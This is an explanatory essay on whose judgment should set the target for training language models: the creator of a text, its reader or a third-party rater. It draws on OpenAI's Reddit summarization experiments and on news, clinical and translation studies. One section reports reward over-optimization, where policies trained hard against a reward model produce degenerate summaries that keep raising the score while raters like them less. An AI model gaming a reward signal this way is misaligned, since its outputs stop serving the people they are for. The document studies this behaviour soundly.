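# Creator Intent and Third-Party Rater Preference as Targets for Training AI Models

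## How a model is given a target, and whose judgment can set it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to do it well. To make it good at summarizing, translating or answering questions, developers train it further, which requires a standard for which outputs are better. People supply that standard, and they often disagree. Whose judgment should count is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

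Suppose Mara, who buys parts for a firm that builds irrigation systems, sends her manager Tom a long email. Customs is holding a shipment of pumps, which will arrive on 15 June instead of 1 June. She has called two other suppliers, neither of which can do better, and she apologises. Near the end she mentions that since March she has been doing a departed colleague's job as well as her own. Tom has to phone a customer in ten minutes, so he asks an AI model for a one-sentence summary. The model could produce any of these:

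- A: Mara has been doing two people's jobs since March, and now the pump order is late.
- B: The pumps will arrive on 15 June, not 1 June.
- C: Customs has delayed the pumps by two weeks, two other suppliers can do no better, and Mara apologises.

Mara would pick A because she wrote the email hoping that Tom would hire somebody. Tom would pick B. A contractor hired to compare summaries of strangers' emails would probably pick C, which covers most of the email and reads well, and none of the three would have misread anything.

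### The five parties

Mara is the creator, the person who produced the source text. The term also covers people who write references, which are human-made examples that developers use to train a model or to compare with its outputs. Tom is the requester, who asks the model for an output, and also the reader, who will use it. The contractor is a rater, a third party who judges outputs but neither wrote the source nor needs the result. The designers build the model and write the rater's instructions.

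One person can hold several of these roles. Tom was both requester and reader, but if his assistant had asked for the summary on his behalf, the assistant would have been the requester. If Mara had asked a model to shorten her own draft, she would have been both creator and requester, and Tom would still have been the reader.

Real projects mix the roles further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote some of the requests, wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, so they were requesters, creators and raters at once. Other requests came from OpenAI's customers, and for those the contractors had to infer what a stranger had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could read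 a request differently from how the user meant it. They also acknowledge that a customer and the customer's end users may want different things. For example, a company might like a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want.

Designers may rate few outputs themselves, but they make choices before the raters start. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the main ones: whom to hire, how to word the question, how to check the answers, and what to do when raters disagree.

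### Imitating the creator's text

The simplest way to give a model a target is to show it what a person wrote. This is imitation learning, which practitioners usually call supervised fine-tuning. The model takes in a source text x, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the reference y, token by token:

maximize log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. If the policy gives probability 0.2 to the word the creator used next, that word contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.8, the contribution rises to about −0.22. The sum usually covers only the response, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on this kind of training, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

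So the creator's text is the target in a fairly strict sense. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of example texts and the model's distribution. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a model with zero divergence would write what the creators wrote, as often as they wrote it.

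Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that training a model to imitate human-written references gives it an incentive to put probability on all of them, including the poor ones. The objective also doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example of the same problem. If half of all people believe a misconception, developers may want a model to know about it, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

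A more practical difficulty is that a model has nothing to imitate unless somebody writes a reference summary, and Mara wrote only the email. Some creators do supply one. People who write long Reddit posts often add their own short summary, and Stiennon and colleagues trained on those. Otherwise the designers must pay somebody to write a reference or generate one with a model. Much of the example text in use today comes from other language models, so its "creator" is not a person.

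### Learning from comparisons

Some requests have a right answer that a program can check, but many don't. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but a person can still choose. Choosing is also often easier than writing a good example, which is a large part of the appeal of training on human preferences.

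In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers first take a source text, sample two outputs, and ask a rater which is better. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, then mark their confidence in their choice on a nine-point scale. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

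Raters are slow and cost money, so designers next fit a reward model, which predicts what raters would choose. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a source text and an output into a single number, the score r(x, y). The standard way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one item to another as σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair that a rater has judged, training then reduces

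loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores summaries C and A of Mara's email 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer C. If the rater picks C, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training moves the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient a little more than twice as large.

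The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart, so a score has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each output has one underlying strength, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. This is a strong assumption when people want different things. Suppose half the raters always choose summary A over summary B, and the other half always choose B over A. The best fit is a score difference of zero and a prediction of 50%, the same as if nobody could tell the summaries apart. The scores therefore don't show whether raters were unsure or were certain and disagreed with each other.

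With the reward model in place, designers train the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. What the policy maximizes is the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

π₀ is the policy before this stage, normally the product of imitation learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If training has made some summary 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23, and a score of 1.2 is worth only 0.97. They give two reasons for it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one stock type of output, and it holds the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model was fitted, since scores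 for anything very different are unreliable.

The penalty also affects whose judgment sets the target. Because π₀ imitates references, a larger β keeps the model closer to what creators wrote, while a smaller β gives more weight to the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result that the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two summaries score 1.2 and 0.4, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one grow, relative to π₀, by a factor of exp(0.8/β), which is 2.2 when β is 1 and about nine million when β is 0.05. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but at a β that small the raters' choices clearly dominate. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty, mostly in settings where a program checks the answers.

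Direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still fits the policy to choices that somebody made. AI judges can make the comparisons instead, but the judge in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applied principles that people had picked, and the paper acknowledges that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles".

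### Win rate and the three standards

To find out whether any of this worked, designers usually run more comparisons. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the model's output to the reference. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define it more generally, as an average over source texts x, model outputs y and an opponent's outputs y₀:

win rate = average of P( judge prefers y to y₀, given x )

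They prove that win rate, up to a rescaling of the probabilities, is the only way to evaluate a model that respects both the choices in the comparison data and how often each text and output occurs. This is a good reason to take win rates seriously, but the proof takes the judge as given. Designers can specify the source texts and the two competitors directly, but the preferences they collect depend on the setting.

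For Mara's email, the model's win rate depends on who judges. Suppose the model outputs C and the reference is A, which Mara wrote herself. The win rate on this one email is then 100% if the contractor judges and 0% if Mara does. Tom would prefer B but would accept C, because it at least tells him how long the delay is.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues used an earlier model trained by imitation learning as their baseline, so a win in their comparisons does not directly show that raters prefer the model to a human writer.

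There are three standards so far. Creator intent is what the creator meant to say and wanted the text to achieve. Reader utility is how far the output helps its reader understand, decide or act, measured by results rather than by whether the reader likes it. Rater preference is the output a rater picks from two or more under given instructions.

Designers often ask raters to stand in for the other two parties. Stiennon and colleagues told raters to consider, among other things, whether a summary is "reader-friendly" and whether it serves the same purpose as the original post. A rater who follows these instructions is estimating what somebody like Tom would find clear and what somebody like Mara was trying to do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide useful terms for this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, a study of emotion in text. A first-party label comes from the person whose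 text, need or state of mind is being judged, and a third-party label comes from somebody else. Nearly all the comparisons in the InstructGPT and Reddit projects are third-party labels, and the designers made the final decision about what counted as a good one. Stiennon and colleagues define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

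When creator intent, reader utility and rater preference favour different outputs, which should designers train a model towards? And how much does a high win rate among raters over human-written references prove about creator intent and reader utility?

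## The Reddit experiments in which models beat the authors' own summaries

Posters on Reddit, a discussion site, usually label the summaries they add to their own long posts "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". As Syed, Völske and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Summarization for Social Media*, the phrase began as a complaint that readers left under long posts, and posters responded by adding their own summaries. A public dataset holds about three million of these posts. It is unusual because the same person wrote each post and its reference summary, so a TL;DR is the creator's own view of what mattered.

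In two OpenAI experiments with this dataset, paid raters preferred a model's summaries to the posters' own. The researchers took the first result as a warning and the second as a success. One of the main things they changed in between was how they recruited and trained the raters.

### The 2019 experiment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each of 60,000 judgments, a rater read a post and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgments and trained the language model against it. Under the raters' short instructions, a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the text.

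Raters preferred the trained model's summary to the poster's in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying, and when they checked the summaries, they saw that the model was mostly copying, using whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time. An untrained program that copied the first three sentences of every post beat the posters' summaries 97% of the time and the trained model's by 55% to 45%.

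In one post from their samples, a fan of the musician Emma Blackery explains over several paragraphs that Blackery's songs move them to tears and also make them envious. The poster's TL;DR is "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model's summary consists of the post's early sentences, starting with the fact that the poster has been a musician for many years. The poster's TL;DR is obviously a joke and conveys the feeling of the post rather well, but a rater with those instructions would find it hard to defend as an accurate statement of the important points.

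In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers wrote that the posters' own summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better than the model's copied ones. They suspected that raters were working fast and had found a shortcut, selecting a summary if they saw that it copied the post. Copied sentences are usually true (the researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate), and nobody had told the raters to penalize copying. On these four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed less than half the time.

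Syed and colleagues got a very different result the same year. They ran a public competition on TL;DR data and had crowdworkers judge the entries on 100 posts, with three workers per post. The workers rated 90 of the posters' summaries as sufficient, meaning they captured the main point, against 73 for the best model. In a separate task that required a written reason for every score, the workers found no major problem with the posters' summaries in 178 of 300 judgments, against 137 for the best model. Two of the models scored slightly higher than the posters on writing quality alone.

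The two studies are compatible, because the competition's models had not trained on raters' choices and no entry just copied the opening of the post. Still, the posters' own summaries lost 96% of the time in one study and finished first on content in the other. Raters are probably less able to rely on a shortcut when they are asked about the main point and for their reasons than when they choose quickly among four summaries.

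Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out a problem with their evaluation. The raters who judged the final model came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained it. A high win rate therefore shows that training fitted the model to the raters, but not whether the raters were judging what the researchers cared about.

### The 2020 experiment

For the second attempt, Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into the raters. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. After some of the comparisons in their paid training, new raters immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and fired the lowest performers. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements.

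They also removed duplicate posts, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts on certain topics, such as suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens. That left 287,790 posts. They then required each reference TL;DR to be between 24 and 48 tokens long, which cut the set to 123,169 posts. About two thirds of these are about relationships.

The length requirement made the posters' summaries harder to beat by removing very short TL;DRs, which tended to be poor. The researchers' reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of losing a comparison by exp(0.5), or about 1.6. The requirement also removed every poster who had deliberately written something tiny, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic."

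The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summary to the poster's 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time. When a model ten times the size of the smaller one was trained only to imitate TL;DRs, raters preferred its summary to the poster's 43% of the time.

In a separate exercise, raters scored individual summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the important information they included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Summaries from the larger preference-trained model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those from an imitation model of the same size. The preference-trained model beat the imitation model on all four scales, most clearly on coverage.

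The imitation models thus wrote summaries about as good as the posters' or a little worse, as their training objective would suggest. Two of the paper's measurements also show the limits of imitation. ROUGE, a standard automatic score, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with the reference summary. When raters compared two summaries from the imitation models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the preference-trained model, this fell to about 50%, the level of chance. The probability that an imitation model assigned to a summary predicted raters' choices between these summaries no better. Among summaries that raters already considered good, closeness to what a poster would have written no longer predicted which one they would choose.

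### How much of the win was length

Summaries that cover more tend to be longer, and raters liked longer ones. The models adapted by writing close to the maximum of 48 tokens. A sceptic could therefore say that the models won only because their summaries were longer.

To test this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, with two inputs: which system wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In effect this gives

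log-odds that a rater prefers the model = (a_model − a_reference) + b · log(model's length / reference's length)

Here each a is a system's quality apart from length, and b is the effect of length. If the two summaries are equally long, the logarithm of the length ratio is 0 and the last term disappears, leaving an estimate of how often the model would win at equal length. For the larger model, this estimate was about 65%, down from 70%. In log-odds, that is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the model's advantage over the posters. Length also accounts for about a third of the gap between the preference-trained model and the imitation model of the same size.

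Most of the model's advantage therefore remains after the correction for length. The researchers also compared summaries of similar length directly and found the preference-trained model ahead across the range. But the correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail. For a reader with plenty of time, ten extra words of context may improve the summary, in which case the correction understates its quality. Tom, with ten minutes before his phone call, would rather not have them. Which reader the raters should have had in mind depends on what the summary is for, and the researchers acknowledge that the desired length is implicitly part of the task.

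The reward model also favored longer summaries more strongly than the raters did. The researchers had people make small improvements to existing summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward models chose the edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, the human judges and the larger reward model both chose it nearly 90% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people chose it about 76% of the time and the reward model only about 65%. Training against that reward model would push summaries to be longer than the raters wanted.

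### A first date at the beach

Stiennon and colleagues print one short post in full as an example. A 20-year-old man is going on his first date tomorrow, to the beach, with a girl he met at a festival. He had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date with her. He says he is "really nervous and excited". They will take half an hour to cycle there, and he has no plan after that, so he is "a bit scared". He wants to know what to bring and what to do.

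The poster's own TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and then asks his two questions. The larger preference-trained model wrote that he was going on his first ever date the next day and cycling to the beach, asked for tips, and added "I'm a bit nervous and excited". The imitation model left out his feelings.

The model's summary is more informative for strangers in some respects. The poster's "First date after 3 years in a relationship" sounds as though he has just left a long relationship and is dating again, which is not what the post describes. The model's summary doesn't give that impression, and it also mentions that the date is tomorrow, which matters to anyone giving advice.

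The two summaries differ on his state of mind, and it's not obvious which is right. In his own summary he was "terrified", a word that doesn't appear in the post. The model wrote "a bit nervous", but in the post he was really nervous and a bit scared. Judged against the post, he overstated his fear and the model understated it. But only he knows how he felt, and he chose "terrified", though he may have been exaggerating for effect, as people on Reddit do. A rater can only guess at this from the post, and the paper gives no ratings for the example.

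It does give ratings for another post on a similar subject. An 18-year-old has been on a few dates with a girl from school and can't tell whether she sees it as a relationship. In his TL;DR he writes, "Feelings were obviously mutual. Took it slow due to exams." In the post he mentions flirting, exams and a kiss that landed on the cheek, but he doesn't say that the feelings were mutual or that they took it slow because of the exams. A rater gave his summary 7 out of 7 for coverage and coherence, but 4 for accuracy and 6 overall. The summaries from both preference-trained models got 7 on everything.

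The rater followed the rules correctly, but the poster lost marks for accuracy about his own life because his summary included a fact he had left out of the post. He presumably knew better than anyone why he had taken it slow. Facts that the creator knows but the rater cannot see are called private information.

Raters sometimes scored the poster's own summary above the models' summaries. In another of the paper's examples, a 20-year-old forgot to give her boss her schedule from a second job and asked how to make up for it. Her TL;DR asked what to say to her "(scary/intimidating) boss". The rater gave her TL;DR 6 overall and gave the summaries from both preference-trained models 5. Neither model's summary mentioned that the boss was frightening, a detail in the post that affects what advice would be useful.

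### What the researchers told the raters

The instructions for comparing summaries describe a good summary as a shorter text that "tries to accomplish the same purpose and conveys the same information" as the post. They then list six qualities, with the more important ones generally nearer the top:

1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: whether it is reader-friendly.
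3. Accuracy: whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: whether it serves the same purpose.
5. Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
6. Style: whether it is in the style of the original.

The purpose criterion concerns creator intent. The guide for the 1-to-7 scores repeats the idea under coverage, where a good summary should match the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. When raters later judged summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues told them to put less emphasis on whether a summary matched the article's intent.

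The raters in the Reddit experiments had instructions to consider intent, and some of the models' success may come from expressing posters' purposes clearly, so it would be wrong to describe the result as raters preferring their own taste to creator intent. A model that turns a rambling post into a plain request for advice arguably serves the poster better than the poster's own careless TL;DR.

Raters could, however, consider intent as it appeared in the post. A summary that said anything not mentioned in the post, however small, could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, and one substantial addition brought it down to 4. This rule is sensible for models, which have almost certainly made up any fact they add, but a fact added by the poster is probably true. Raters applied the rule to both, so a poster's extra knowledge could only lower the score. The cap applied to the 1-to-7 scores, so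 it affects the comparison of 45% with 23% perfect scores but not the win rates directly. But accuracy in the pairwise comparisons also meant agreement with the post, and the same raters probably penalized additions there too.

The researchers also judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Posters were writing for people who could also see the title and the full post, since a TL;DR usually sits at the bottom of the post. Leaving out something already in the title is acceptable on Reddit, but a summary that did so would lose marks in the experiment. The experiment also did not measure reader utility, since nobody checked whether people who saw the model's summary gave better advice.

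### Agreement with whom

Stiennon and colleagues checked their raters by doing some of the comparisons themselves. On a set of pairs from one imitation model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raters and researchers also agreed 73% of the time on the comparisons behind the main results. Random choices would agree half the time. By this measure the researchers had fixed the problem of 2019, because raters now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

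The researchers had fixed the problem by teaching raters their standard and keeping those who learned it. This was reasonable, since the researchers' own judgments defined the task. The 77% therefore measures how well the raters represented the researchers, and it reveals little about the posters, who took no part in the study. Nobody asked the posters which summary of their post they preferred, or whether the model had understood what they wanted.

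Posters could have settled some of the disagreements between raters. A woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14, and that she dreads trying on dresses in front of her future mother-in-law in case she breaks down. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, since she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and the second accurate but too narrow. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. More raters would give a more precise estimate of what raters think, but the woman herself is the obvious person to ask about her own post.

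When the researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Taking the majority choice of three raters instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. So part of the disagreement was noise or oversight, which more effort could remove. This makes the raters look more reliable as judges of the researchers' question. The experiment didn't test whether removing it would also bring the raters closer to the posters.

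### The check on news highlights

The researchers looked closely at why references scored lower in the part of the project that used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These references are the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published with each article. Raters gave the highlights an average score of 5.54 out of 7 and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights, but they still scored 5.68 after a correction for length.

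With the 2019 results in mind, the researchers checked whether this was an error by the raters. In a sample of 143 comparisons, they found 20 in which the rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the highlights, and 7 in which the reverse happened. They then read the raters' explanations for the 20. In 13, the highlights left out a key point of the article, often because the writer had assumed that readers had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. In 10, the highlights contained facts that weren't in the article, so some highlights had both problems. Excluding the 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the gap.

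One of the paper's sample articles shows how this happens. The headline says that a technology firm is using pole-dancing robots to attract people in Shoreditch, a district of London. The highlights say that the robots are made of old car parts, have CCTV cameras for heads, and were originally part of an artist's show. These highlights work well under the headline because they add interesting details, but someone who reads only the highlights won't learn about the firm, the event or the dancing. A rater gave them 3 out of 7, and gave the article's first three sentences a 7.

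Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable and that treating highlights as reference summaries was potentially the mistake. That seems right, and it limits what the comparison can show about writers. The journalists were writing for readers who had a headline in front of them, which is a different job from the one the raters were judging. The paper reports this check only for news articles, not for heavily rejected TL;DRs, so it's unclear how many of the posters' losses came from bad summaries and how many from the same kind of mismatch, though both occur. In Syed and colleagues' competition, workers complained of missing context in 69 of their 300 judgments of posters' summaries.

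### What the reward model learned about purpose

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their two reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was clearly worse. When they swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, both models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time, but the models did less well on a test of purpose.

For this test, the researchers took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves without asking for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of each poster's own TL;DR, misrepresenting what the poster wanted, and had the reward models compare this version with the original. The smaller model preferred the original only 34.3% of the time, while the larger one preferred it 74.5% of the time.

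The likely reason is that most posts in the dataset ask for advice. Ending with a question is usually a sign that a summary matches the purpose of the post, and the smaller reward model seems to have learned to score such summaries higher whether or not the question belonged. The larger model did much better, though it still got about a quarter of cases wrong. But it did worse when a post's title was compared with the same title repeated twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the larger one only 58.4%.

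Errors like these matter more the harder one trains against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took an earlier reward model and trained a series of policies against it, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting point, then asked raters to compare the results with the posters' summaries. At first, more training made the summaries better. Beyond a certain point, raters preferred them less often even though their predicted scores kept rising. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of posters' summaries.

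The most extreme policy wrote strange summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". For a post by a tenant with a broken fridge, it described a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Nearly every example describes somebody as stubborn or something similar and ends with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. However, they read like a parody of a Reddit advice request and contain very little besides the features that usually earned a high score.

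This over-optimization doesn't explain the main result. That policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models, and people, not the reward model, judged the final comparisons. The over-optimization does show that raters are a useful check, since they noticed the decline while the reward model's scores were still rising. Smaller errors, such as an unnecessary "What should I do?", are harder to rule out, because a rater with many posts to get through may not mind them.

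### The researchers' own caveats

Stiennon and colleagues' models beat the human-written summaries, but those summaries were not of the highest possible quality, so OpenAI's account of the project cautions that the models had "likely not reached human-level performance". Posters write TL;DRs quickly and without pay. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer remarked that such reference summaries are usually noisy, and another praised the care taken in the human evaluation.

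The quality of the references also affects the comparison between imitation and training on preferences. The imitation models learned from summaries that amateurs wrote for free. The preference-trained models started from the same summaries but also drew on thousands of hours of paid judgment. A fairer test would have spent the same money on training an imitation model on careful references, but the researchers said this was too expensive. The gap between 43% and 61% therefore shows that paid judgments improved on imitating TL;DRs, but not that comparisons are a better use of a rater's time than writing good examples.

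Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their main motivation was to align algorithms "with the designer's preferences". OpenAI added that the method can train a model towards a definition of good behaviour but can't supply the definition. The researchers thought it would probably be wrong to treat their own labels as the gold standard for tasks on which people disagree. They recommended that people from the groups a technology affects help define good behaviour and work as raters.

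The researchers thought that summarization was simple enough to be an exception, since "deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward". Their own examples make this doubtful. The man with the beach date would disagree with the raters' rulebook about whether "terrified" belongs in the summary, and the researchers agreed on only about three quarters of comparisons. The technology also affects posters, because a first-person summary represents them to everyone who doesn't read the post.

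## What a win over a human-written reference proves

When raters prefer a model's output to a human-written reference, it is tempting to conclude that designers should train models towards raters' choices and stop training them towards what creators write. The Reddit results invite this inference, and similar results exist for news and translation. Spelled out, the argument has at least four premises:

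1. The reference shows what its creator could do.
2. The raters judge the quality that the creator was aiming at.
3. The raters are competent to judge it.
4. The average win hides no systematic loss, on some kinds of text or for some of the people concerned.

Therefore, rater preference is a better training target than the creator's text.

The conclusion is weaker if any premise is false, but the remedy depends on which one. Designers may only need better references if the creators were careless, whereas a win judged by incompetent raters proves little.

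### News summaries with a different human opponent

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested whether references reflect how well people can write by comparing the same model's summaries with a new set of human-written summaries instead of the references.

They started with two standard datasets. One uses the same CNN and Daily Mail highlights that OpenAI's researchers had examined. The other, XSum, takes the bold opening sentence of a BBC article as the reference and removes it from the article. The journalist wrote that sentence to open the story, so it can contain names and facts that the rest never repeats. Crowdworkers gave the XSum references an average faithfulness score of 0.37, where 1 means they judged every summary consistent with its article. Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow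 instructions, scored 0.97. With five XSum references in its prompt as examples, its score fell to 0.77, apparently because it learned from them to add facts that weren't in the article.

The researchers then recruited six freelance writers through a qualification round and asked them for summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They paid $4 per article, which took 12 to 15 minutes. To stop length from deciding the result, they had the model write about 50 words too, which required asking it for 25. Six raters compared 100 pairs of summaries.

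This time the raters chose the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often, even though the styles were easy to tell apart. The model's copied passages averaged about 12 words and the freelancers' about two. Individual raters had stable preferences, but these differed from rater to rater, so the even split doesn't mean that they found the summaries equally good. Their agreement on which summary was better was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.32 on which contained more facts.

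One rater had also written summaries for the study. This person wrote mostly in their own words, like the other freelancers, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may want different things when they write and when they judge. If so, training a model to imitate a person's writing would give it a different target from training it to fit that person's choices. But this result comes from one rater judging 100 pairs, and chance could easily produce 57%.

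A model that had clearly beaten the old references only matched freelancers hired to write summaries. Much of its earlier win came from the weakness of the old references, which the datasets' builders had taken from news sites. Even the new summaries may not be the freelancers' best work, given the pay. A current model would probably beat them, and that would be more informative than beating BBC opening sentences, because the freelancers knew how long the summaries should be, what they were for and who would read them.

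### Clinical summaries for colleagues

Zhang and colleagues' freelancers wrote for imaginary newsletter readers, but other freelancers rated their work. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) matched the writer's aim and the rater's question more closely. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, with citations, for practising clinicians and trainees. They knew that colleagues would judge the answers for correctness and usefulness. Three models (Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) answered the same questions through a system that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, selected relevant abstracts, summarized each one and combined the summaries.

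Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions they had not written about, without being told who wrote them. They preferred another specialist's answer in 26 of 50 cases. Random choice would give 12 or 13, so this is a clear lead, though the 50 choices came from only ten people and covered only ten questions.

The scores were closer. Raters started at ten and deducted a point for each flaw they found. On correctness, the specialists averaged 9.14 and Sonnet 9.12, and their averages on conciseness were the same. The specialists led on usefulness by 8.14 to 7.34, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four scales.

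The difference was therefore fairly clear when raters chose a favourite, but nearly disappeared in the flaw counts. In their comments, raters praised answers that selected the right details, cited the most important trials and interpreted the evidence. One wrote that an author seemed to be "trying to help readers interpret the data as a clinician". A summary can lack these qualities even if it has no identifiable errors. Raters didn't always prefer the specialists' answers, though. One correctly identified the human answer to a question but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

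The raters identified the human text 64% of the time, so some may have favoured an answer because they recognized it as a colleague's work. The models' answers also date from early 2025, and newer models might well win. Because the writers had an average of 21.9 years of medical experience, the study can't separate the effect of a shared aim from that of skill. Still, these references were much harder to beat than a TL;DR or a set of news highlights, and the raters, as the intended readers, could reward what the writers were trying to do.

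### Translation and the competence of raters

A translation can read well but be wrong, and a rater who doesn't know the source language may not notice. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition in which people rate machine translations, usually with some human ones mixed in. In the 2020 ratings, several systems outranked professional human translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had new raters judge many of the same translations.

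Some of these raters were crowdworkers and some were professional translators, and both used a scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found. In this method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a major error usually costs 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. The researchers compared ten translations in each direction, human ones included. The human translations ranked as follows:

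| Human translation | WMT's 2020 ratings | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

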